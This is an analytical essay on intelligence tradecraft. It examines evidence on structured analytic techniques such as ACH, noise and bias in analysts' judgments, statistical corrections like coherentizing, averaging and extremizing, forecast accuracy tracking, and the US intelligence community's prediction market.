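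A warning against overconfidence therefore makes sense for officials who answer quickly on unfamiliar subjects, but it would probably have made the Canadian unit's forecasts worse. An agency would need to measure the bias in the kind of judgment it wants to correct, rather than sort its staff into bold and cautious people, because the analysts who took the calibration course were overconfident on one task and underconfident on the other.

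Friedman also randomly assigned 689 participants to read a warning that earlier participants had been overconfident and would have done better with less certainty, while 643 received no warning. The message took about two minutes to read. The warned group had a better average Brier score (0.274, compared with 0.291), and greater caution accounted for about 91% of the improvement. Much as Mandel and Tetlock predict, the warning made people generally more cautious, which helped because nearly everyone was overconfident to begin with. Participants answered the questions straight after reading the message, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

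An agency might reasonably accept some underconfidence to avoid overconfidence. Mandel and Barnes call underconfidence "the lesser of two evils", because overconfident forecasts give policymakers certainty that the evidence does not justify. Mandel and Tetlock do not dispute this, but they complain that treating bias as one-sided lets agencies avoid deciding how much of one error to accept to reduce the other.

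Mandel and Tetlock extend the argument to confirmation bias, suggesting that broad warnings could make analysts second-guess themselves endlessly. This is more speculative, and they cite no experiment that shows it. One of Friedman's results suggests that a specific instruction may be better than a general warning. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and asked others about the reverse. Across questions like this, the average probabilities for the two versions summed to 110% instead of 100%, which suggests that people too readily accept whichever claim they are asked about. Friedman recommends considering several hypotheses together, which is also the most defensible part of ACH.

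### Noise and the meaning of "consistency"

Mandel and Tetlock say that noise gets virtually no attention in tradecraft. This is a little too strong, because the official probability bands for terms such as "likely" address the problem Kent discovered, that people interpret the same phrase differently. But the bands standardise only how analysts express a conclusion, not how they reach it.

Structured techniques are supposed to help with that by giving everyone the same steps. Mandel and Tetlock reply that the steps leave so many choices open that the techniques are "covert greenhouses for noise production". In ACH, an analyst with 12 items of evidence and four hypotheses has to make 48 ratings of "consistency", a word that can mean several things. Suppose the hypothesis is that a country is about to invade its neighbour, and the evidence is that it has moved troops to the border. The analyst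 could be judging:

- **How probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true.** A country planning an invasion would almost certainly move troops, so the rating might be +2.
- **How probable the hypothesis is given the evidence.** If most troop movements are exercises, an invasion is still unlikely, and the rating might be −1.
- **Whether one necessarily follows from the other.** An invasion by land requires troops at the border, but troops at the border do not prove that an invasion is coming. The rating depends on which way round the analyst asks the question.
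- **Whether one makes the other plausible.** Troop movements make an invasion more plausible without proving it, so the rating might be +1.
- **How closely the evidence resembles the hypothesis.** Troops at a border look like the start of an invasion, which suggests +2.

Mandel and Tetlock suspect that analysts most often judge by resemblance. If so, a method meant to reduce bias would encourage the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that psychologists have linked to several biases. However, their claim that ACH leaves the meaning to the analyst does not apply equally to all versions. Mandel and colleagues point out that under the British handbook, analysts should ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. This is the right question for comparing hypotheses with Bayes' theorem, and other agencies could easily adopt it.

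Analysts who shared a definition could still disagree about when an inconsistency deserves −2 instead of −1. For example, three analysts could agree completely about eight items of evidence and differ only in how improbable an item must be before they rate it −2. Items 1 to 5 count against hypothesis A, and each had a 30% chance of appearing if A is true. Items 6 to 8 count against hypothesis B, and had chances of 5%, 5% and 15% if B is true. Each item had a 60% chance of appearing under the other hypothesis, and all three analysts treat it as consistent with that hypothesis.

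| | Gives −2 if the chance is below | Score for A | Score for B | Hypothesis ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 20% | −5 | −6 | A |
| Analyst 2 | 10% | −5 | −5 | Tie |
| Analyst 3 | 1% | −5 | −3 | B |

Under ACH's scoring rule, Analysts 1 and 3 reach opposite conclusions from identical views of the evidence, whereas Bayes' theorem gives a single answer. Each of the first five items doubles the odds of B relative to A, a factor of 32 in total. The last three favour A by factors of 12, 12 and 4, or 576 in total. If the hypotheses started out equally probable and the items are independent under each, A is 18 times as probable as B, so Analyst 3 backs the less probable hypothesis without having misjudged any of the evidence.

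Breaking a judgment into many parts can also reduce noise. If an analyst accidentally rates one cell a little too high and another a little too low, the errors tend to cancel when the analyst adds up the ratings. A personal threshold affects every similar cell in the same direction, so its effects do not cancel. Whether ACH increases or reduces noise overall therefore depends on which kind of variation is larger, and only an experiment can show that.

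### Evidence that the techniques add noise

Mandel and Tetlock give the example of the Admiralty code, which intelligence services use to grade reports from human sources. A letter grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number grades the information from 1 (completely credible) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the source's reliability or the information's credibility can't be judged. When analysts used these grades to estimate the probability that information was accurate, their estimates were unreliable if the two grades did not match, as with an improbable report from a completely reliable source. Agreement between analysts fell sharply as the mismatch grew.

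This shows that a standard scale does not guarantee consistent judgments. But the code is a grading system, not a structured analytic technique, and we cannot tell from this finding whether analysts would agree more without it. The 2018 experiment in Britain is more direct evidence about ACH, because analysts with the same training differed over whether to count supporting evidence.

In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) compared people who used ACH with people who did not. Their 227 participants, Canadians with university degrees, read six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case contained a background check and statements from two informants with Admiralty grades.

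The cases formed three pairs with equivalent evidence but swapped hypotheses. In one case, a top-rated informant called the suspect a gang member, while the background check and a poorly rated informant pointed to a street artist. In the matching case, each source pointed the other way. A consistent person would give "gang member" in one case the same probability as "street artist" in the other. These probabilities differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it.

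The difference between the groups just missed the usual standard for significance (p = .051), and the effect was small (0.20 standard deviations). Karvetski and Mandel found no significant differences on several other measures of coherence, so this one could easily be due to chance. Most of the inconsistency was there without ACH. Still, there was no sign that ACH improved consistency, which is a problem for the claim that structure makes judgments more reliable. The result concerns variation within one person, so it does not show whether different people using ACH would disagree more with one another.

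The ratings in the matrix also suggest that people judge consistency partly by resemblance. If a participant thought an informant's claim had a 50% chance of being true, the claim should have counted equally for both hypotheses. Instead, participants' ratings favoured the hypothesis the informant had named, about a third as strongly as they did for a claim the participant considered certain. The comparison group did not fill in a matrix, so this does not show that ACH caused the error.

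In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can apply the American analytic standards consistently when they grade reports. Fifteen raters, all graduates or doctoral students in the humanities with experience of marking essays, scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They used eight of the nine official criteria, with detailed descriptions of poor, fair, good and excellent work. Before scoring, they spent two hours practising and discussing their differences.

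Marcoci and colleagues measured agreement between raters with a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1. A single rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.37, which is usually considered poor. Averaging two raters' scores raised it to 0.50, and averaging three raised it to 0.61, just inside the range usually considered good. The researchers therefore recommend at least three raters per report. Much of the disagreement came from the criterion about visual information. Without it, three raters reached 0.76, about as reliable as six raters using all eight criteria.

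An analyst whose report goes to a single reviewer may therefore get a grade that depends heavily on who the reviewer is. Professional reviewers might agree more than these raters did, although Marcoci and colleagues expect real reports to be harder to assess. The experiment tested how raters grade finished reports, not how analysts use structured techniques. It shows that grades can still contain a lot of noise when raters use detailed written standards. It doesn't show that the standards create the noise, because no group graded reports on general impression alone.

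Only the graffiti experiment compared noise with and without a structured technique, and its result was too weak to establish that ACH adds noise. A better test would be to give the same case to many analysts, have a random half use the technique, and compare how much the conclusions vary within each half. Until someone does this, agencies have no good reason to assume that structured techniques make analysts more consistent, and Mandel and Tetlock's claim that the techniques make them less consistent remains a plausible hypothesis.

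## Correcting judgments after the analysis and measuring accuracy

Structured techniques are meant to improve an analyst's judgment during the analysis. Mandel and Tetlock want agencies to also use post-analytic methods, which statistically correct judgments after analysts have made them. Analysts need no new training for this, but they have to express their conclusions as probabilities.

Mandel and Tetlock also propose a different way of choosing methods, in which scientists from outside the intelligence community would put forward competing ideas and test them in experiments or forecasting tournaments. Agencies would then work with the scientists to build the most promising ideas into analysts' routines and run trials there, because a method that does well in a tournament may still fail in an agency. If it fails, the scientists and agencies should find out whether the idea was bad or the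 agency introduced it badly.

The American agencies had already tried the first half of this. From 2010 to 2015 their research funder, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran the ACE programme, in which teams of researchers competed to get the most accurate forecasts out of large groups of people. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters, put them in teams and gave more weight to the best ones. Tetlock therefore has good evidence for this approach, but he also has a stake in it.

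### Coherentizing

Suppose an analyst gives probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% to four hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true. These probabilities add up to 120%. Coherentizing replaces them with the nearest set that adds up to 100%, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. Here it takes 5 percentage points off each, leaving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

This works because the correct probabilities are coherent, so moving the judgments to the nearest coherent set cannot increase their squared distance from the correct probabilities. This guarantee does not cover the mean absolute error. If the correct values were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, as they were for the four tribes in the 2018 experiment, the adjustment would reduce the squared error but leave the mean absolute error at 8.5 points.

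Taking equal amounts off each hypothesis can also rule out one that the analyst thought possible. Estimates of 90%, 80%, 10% and 0% would become 55%, 45%, 0% and 0%. Dividing each estimate by the total avoids this, giving about 50%, 44%, 6% and 0%. Neither method ranks a less likely hypothesis above a more likely one, so an analyst who favoured the wrong tribe would still favour it afterwards.

When Mandel and colleagues coherentized the answers of their 50 British analysts, the mean absolute error fell 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing the answers by their total instead lowered it to 0.13, though one problem is not enough to tell which method is better in general. The improvement was larger among the analysts who had used ACH, and afterwards the two groups were almost equally accurate. Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability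 Judgments*, also found that coherentizing consistently improved accuracy, in an experiment that included forecasts of real events.

An agency can use this correction only if it asks for several probabilities that must be consistent with each other, because a single probability can't be adjusted this way.

### Averaging several analysts

Averaging analysts' judgments reduces noise. If the evidence warrants 60% and three analysts independently say 45%, 62% and 76%, they are off by 11 points on average, but the mean of their answers is 61%. When errors are independent and of similar size, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so errors of 15 points become about 9 points with three analysts and 5 points with nine. Averaging does not reduce a shared bias, such as one from a misleading source that all the analysts relied on.

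To see how many analysts an agency would need, Mandel and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of different sizes from their 50 participants and averaged the coherentized answers. Adding a second person and then a third made a lower error significantly more likely, but adding a fourth or any later person did not. Three analysts working separately would therefore give an agency most of the benefit of averaging. Agencies more often have one analyst write a draft, which colleagues and a manager then review. Reviewers who have read the draft are no longer independent of its author, so their errors are less likely to cancel out.

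With all 50 analysts averaged, the error fell to 0.09, which is 61% below the original 0.23. That sounds impressive, but random answers improve by nearly as much:

| Mean absolute error | Analysts | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| After coherentizing | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| After coherentizing and averaging | 0.09 | 0.135 |
| Total reduction | 61% | 59% |

The 0.135 and 59% follow from simple arithmetic and are not figures from the study. Averaging a great many coherentized random answers gives 25% for each tribe, the same answer someone who knew nothing might give. That answer is off by 13.5 points on average.

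This is a more useful standard for judging the analysts. The typical analyst did slightly worse than this standard even after coherentizing (0.15), while the average of all 50 did a third better (0.09). Mandel and colleagues warn against crediting the reduction in error to the "wisdom of crowds", since there is no wisdom in random numbers. But they also found that the analysts' averages ranked the tribes more accurately as the groups grew, whereas averaging random answers did not improve the ranking, so the analysts did know something about which tribes were likelier.

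The size of the gain also depends on how one measures error. In the experiment the correct answers were probabilities such as 46%, so analysts' estimates could be too high or too low. A real event either happens or does not, so all forecasts of it err in the same direction. If two analysts give an event probabilities of 60% and 80% and it happens, their average absolute error is 0.30, the same as the error of their average forecast of 70%. Averaging still improves the Brier score, from 0.10 to 0.09, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

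### Giving coherent analysts more weight

An average can also give more weight to people whose probabilities are more coherent. In the 2018 experiment, someone who answered 50% for all four tribes would have received only 8% of the weight of a perfectly coherent analyst. The weighted average did slightly worse than a plain average. Mandel and colleagues suggest that coherentizing had already produced most of the improvement the weights could offer.

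Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) later got better results in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, which reanalysed data from 58 students who had answered general-knowledge questions and 2,858 people who had estimated probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle. Weighting people's answers by coherence cut the mean absolute error by up to 21.4% on the first task and up to 38.0% on the second, compared with weighting them equally. These are the best results from many combinations of formula and group size, so an agency that had to choose a formula in advance should expect a smaller improvement.

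They suggest two reasons it can work. In the turtle problem, the rules of probability lead to the right answer, so people who follow them are accurate. In the general-knowledge task, coherence is a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon will give consistent answers about Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin even when the questions are far apart, while someone who is guessing may not. Accordingly, the weights worked better when the researchers separated related questions than when they asked them together.

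But people can also be coherent by accident. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question, which was coherent, and the most extreme weighting formulas gave them so much influence that accuracy fell in large groups. People's coherence on other questions was also a much weaker guide than their coherence on the question at hand, especially for general knowledge, so an agency could not identify its most coherent analysts once and rely on them from then on.

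### Extremizing

Extremizing moves probabilities away from 50%, towards 0 or 100%. A common formula replaces a probability p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. In the same way 30% becomes about 16%, while 50% stays where it is.

Mandel and Barnes tried this on the underconfident Canadian forecasts. The best value of a was 2.2, which cut the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They fitted that value to the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones. They also tested a simpler version that an office could apply by hand, moving each forecast to another value on the unit's own scale. For example, 60% became 75% and 75% became 90%. This did almost as well, with a gap of 4.6 points, but it also turned 90% into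 100%, so a policymaker would see an event described as certain when the analyst had left room for doubt.

To correct one person's forecasts this way, an agency has to know whether that person is overconfident or underconfident. The officials in Friedman's surveys were right only 57% of the time when they said 90%. Extremizing with a = 2 would turn their 90% into almost 99% and make their overconfidence worse. They needed a value below 1, which pulls probabilities towards 50% (a = 0.5 turns 90% into 75%).

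There is another reason to make averaged forecasts more extreme, even if no individual is underconfident. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that random error alone pulls the average towards 50%, because the probability scale has ends. If the evidence warrants 95%, an analyst can be at most 5 points too high but could easily be 15 points too low. If three analysts say 99%, 95% and 80%, their average is about 91%, which is too low.

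Their other reason for extremizing is that people may hold different information. Suppose two analysts start from even odds and each reads a different, independent report that triples the odds of an attack. Each estimates 75%, so their average is also 75%. But someone who had read both reports would put the odds at nine to one, or 90%, which is what extremizing 75% with a = 2 gives. If both analysts had read the same report, 75% would already be right and extremizing would make the estimate too extreme.

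How much to extremize depends on how much the analysts' information overlaps. Colleagues on one desk may read mostly the same reports, so the amount of extremizing that suits a public tournament could be too much for them. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that the method gives forecasters an extra number to choose, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) considers when it is better to make an average less extreme. An agency can only find out whether to extremize its own analysts' forecasts, and by how much, by comparing their past forecasts with what happened.

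### Keeping track of accuracy

To score a forecast, an agency needs a record of the event, the deadline, the probability and the outcome. The forecast "a 70% chance that the government will lose a confidence vote by 30 June" includes the first three, so the agency can score it once the outcome is known. An agency cannot score "the political situation could deteriorate", because the statement doesn't define deterioration, set a deadline or give a probability. About 16% of the forecasts in the Canadian study had no usable probability because the analysts used words like "could" or "might".

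Even a forecast with a numerical probability can be hard to score. One Canadian report gave a 90% probability that mutual distrust would prevent a country and an armed group from turning their relationship of convenience into a stronger alliance. The forecast gave no deadline, so the researchers inferred one from the report, and someone had to decide what counted as a stronger alliance. The researchers also recorded the analyst's experience, the question's difficulty and importance, and how far ahead the forecast was for, which let them see where the errors occurred.

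In Policy Options, Mandel recalls that Barnes had already begun checking the unit's forecasts against events when the two met. He thinks agencies rarely do this partly because it takes so much time. The numbers in the drafts also reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean. Mandel and Irwin (2021) found in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that the forecasts lose a good deal of accuracy if readers rely on their own interpretations of the words, and therefore recommend giving readers the numbers too.

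Some analysts object that nobody can measure accuracy fairly. MITRE, an American research organisation, quotes one who argues that when a forecast event does not happen, the forecast may have been right or wrong. For example, a government might prevent an attack because an analyst warned of it. This is a problem for some warnings, and an agency could handle it by recording whether policy changed or by asking for forecasts that assume it does not. Others say early warnings are useful even when they are less accurate. But a warning of a 15% risk is not a mistake just because nothing happens, and an agency can still check the calibration of many such warnings together.

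Mandel and Tetlock expect tracking to produce surprises about who is accurate. They cite a study in which cancer researchers predicted whether experiments would give the same results when repeated. Expertise in the topic did not make the predictions more accurate, but researchers whose publications had more impact did better. Tetlock had earlier found that political experts were no more accurate inside their own field than outside it.

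Neither study involved intelligence analysts, and the Canadian data are more favorable to experience. In randomly chosen pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, senior analysts had given the higher probability to the event that happened about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for junior analysts. The findings do not contradict each other, because experience is not the same as knowledge of a subject. They suggest that an agency should check its own records before giving anyone's judgment extra weight.

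### The dispute over the American prediction market

In 2010 the American agencies launched a prediction market on their classified network. Participants used points instead of money to trade contracts that paid out if an event happened. If a contract that pays 100 points trades at 60, the traders' combined estimate of the event's probability is about 60%. About 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts.

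*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market's forecasts with those in 41 intelligence reports. Stastny and Lehner posted 99 forecasts from the reports as questions on the market. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so five experienced analysts who did not take part in the market read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. The market's probabilities were on average 11 percentage points closer to the outcomes than these estimates. In November 2018, Mandel and colleagues cited this result as evidence for aggregation.

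Six months later Mandel published a critique, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is...* (2019). The five readers had also given their own forecasts, both before reading each report and at the end, when they had newer information as well. Mandel calculated Brier scores for all of them (lower is better):

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
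| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same estimates, updated with newer information | 0.238 |
| Readers' own final forecasts | 0.150 |

The readers made their first forecasts alone, and these were about as accurate as the market's, so it is hard to credit the market's advantage over the reports to the wisdom of crowds. Mandel also argues that the readers could not put their own opinions aside when they estimated what a report implied. Their own forecasts had a correlation of .52 with those estimates, and the readers whose own forecasts were most accurate also made the reports look most accurate.

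The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. A reader's forecast and a competent report about the same event should partly agree, because both respond to the same facts. The readers also judged different numbers of questions, so some may have had harder ones, which would worsen both of a reader's scores. Mandel's criticism of the design is more convincing. Readers had to turn a whole report into one number, which is difficult, and any mistakes they made counted against the reports. People on the market could also choose their questions and update their forecasts, which analysts writing reports often can't.

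Mandel had himself recommended markets and similar methods, but he concludes that the study neither confirms nor rules out a benefit. He proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, with some analysts using the official terms for likelihood and others using numbers from the start.

The agencies did not keep the market running long enough to find out. No office wanted to take it over permanently, and funding ended in 2020. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had cited it. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who knew about the market or the ACE programme. Sixty per cent blamed bureaucratic obstacles such as a lack of professional incentives, 56% a lack of interest among decision-makers and 48% a lack of awareness that the tools worked. One interviewee suggested that mid-level officials feared a record of their mistakes.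 These are the opinions of a small group unusually familiar with forecasting, but they suggest that evidence of accuracy is not enough to get a method adopted.

### What better accuracy is worth

Mandel and Tetlock argue that a tiny reduction in the chance of a trillion-dollar mistake would justify spending millions on research. Cutting that chance by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, is worth $10 million on average. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, Jason Matheny of RAND makes a similar argument about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, estimating that one percentage point of extra accuracy would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

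The calculation assumes that the research succeeds and that policymakers act on the better judgments. If each has a one-in-ten chance, the research is worth the same $10 million only if it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points when both happen. That is a hundred times the reduction needed if both were certain, though still not an absurd hope. A harder problem is that some decisions may not depend on the forecast. One of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed said that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%.

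The same arithmetic could justify teaching ACH, since a course costs little and might prevent a disaster. It is therefore a better argument for testing which methods work than for adopting any particular one. A trial costs very little compared with the mistakes at stake, and it can also show that a method does harm.

### What agencies have taken up

Much of the activity since 2018 has been further proposals. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended that American agencies state explicit percentages and create a new forecasting platform in a central office such as ODNI. It preferred that the platform combine people's stated probabilities rather than run another prediction market.

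In 2023 Mandel and Daniel Irwin restated the case for recalibrating and averaging analysts' judgments. They suggested testing these corrections on data from the old American market and from Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform run by the British government. They also proposed research into whether better sleep, exercise and nutrition would improve analysts' thinking.

RAND has taken a more conciliatory approach. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes adding forecasting to structured techniques such as scenario planning and red-team analysis, without replacing them. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, brings subject experts and forecasters together. Agencies may find this easier to accept because nobody has to give up a familiar technique.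 But if a technique makes judgments worse, adding forecasts may only hide the damage, so agencies would still need to test each technique separately.

No intelligence agency appears to publish a regular record of its accuracy. Canada has come closest. A government report by Mandel, Barnes and Richards (2013), *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts*, scored 1,422 forecasts. The data behind Mandel and Barnes's later study are public and include the probability, outcome and Brier score of all 1,514 forecasts. Those forecasts end in 2011, so they don't measure the current accuracy of the unit that made them.
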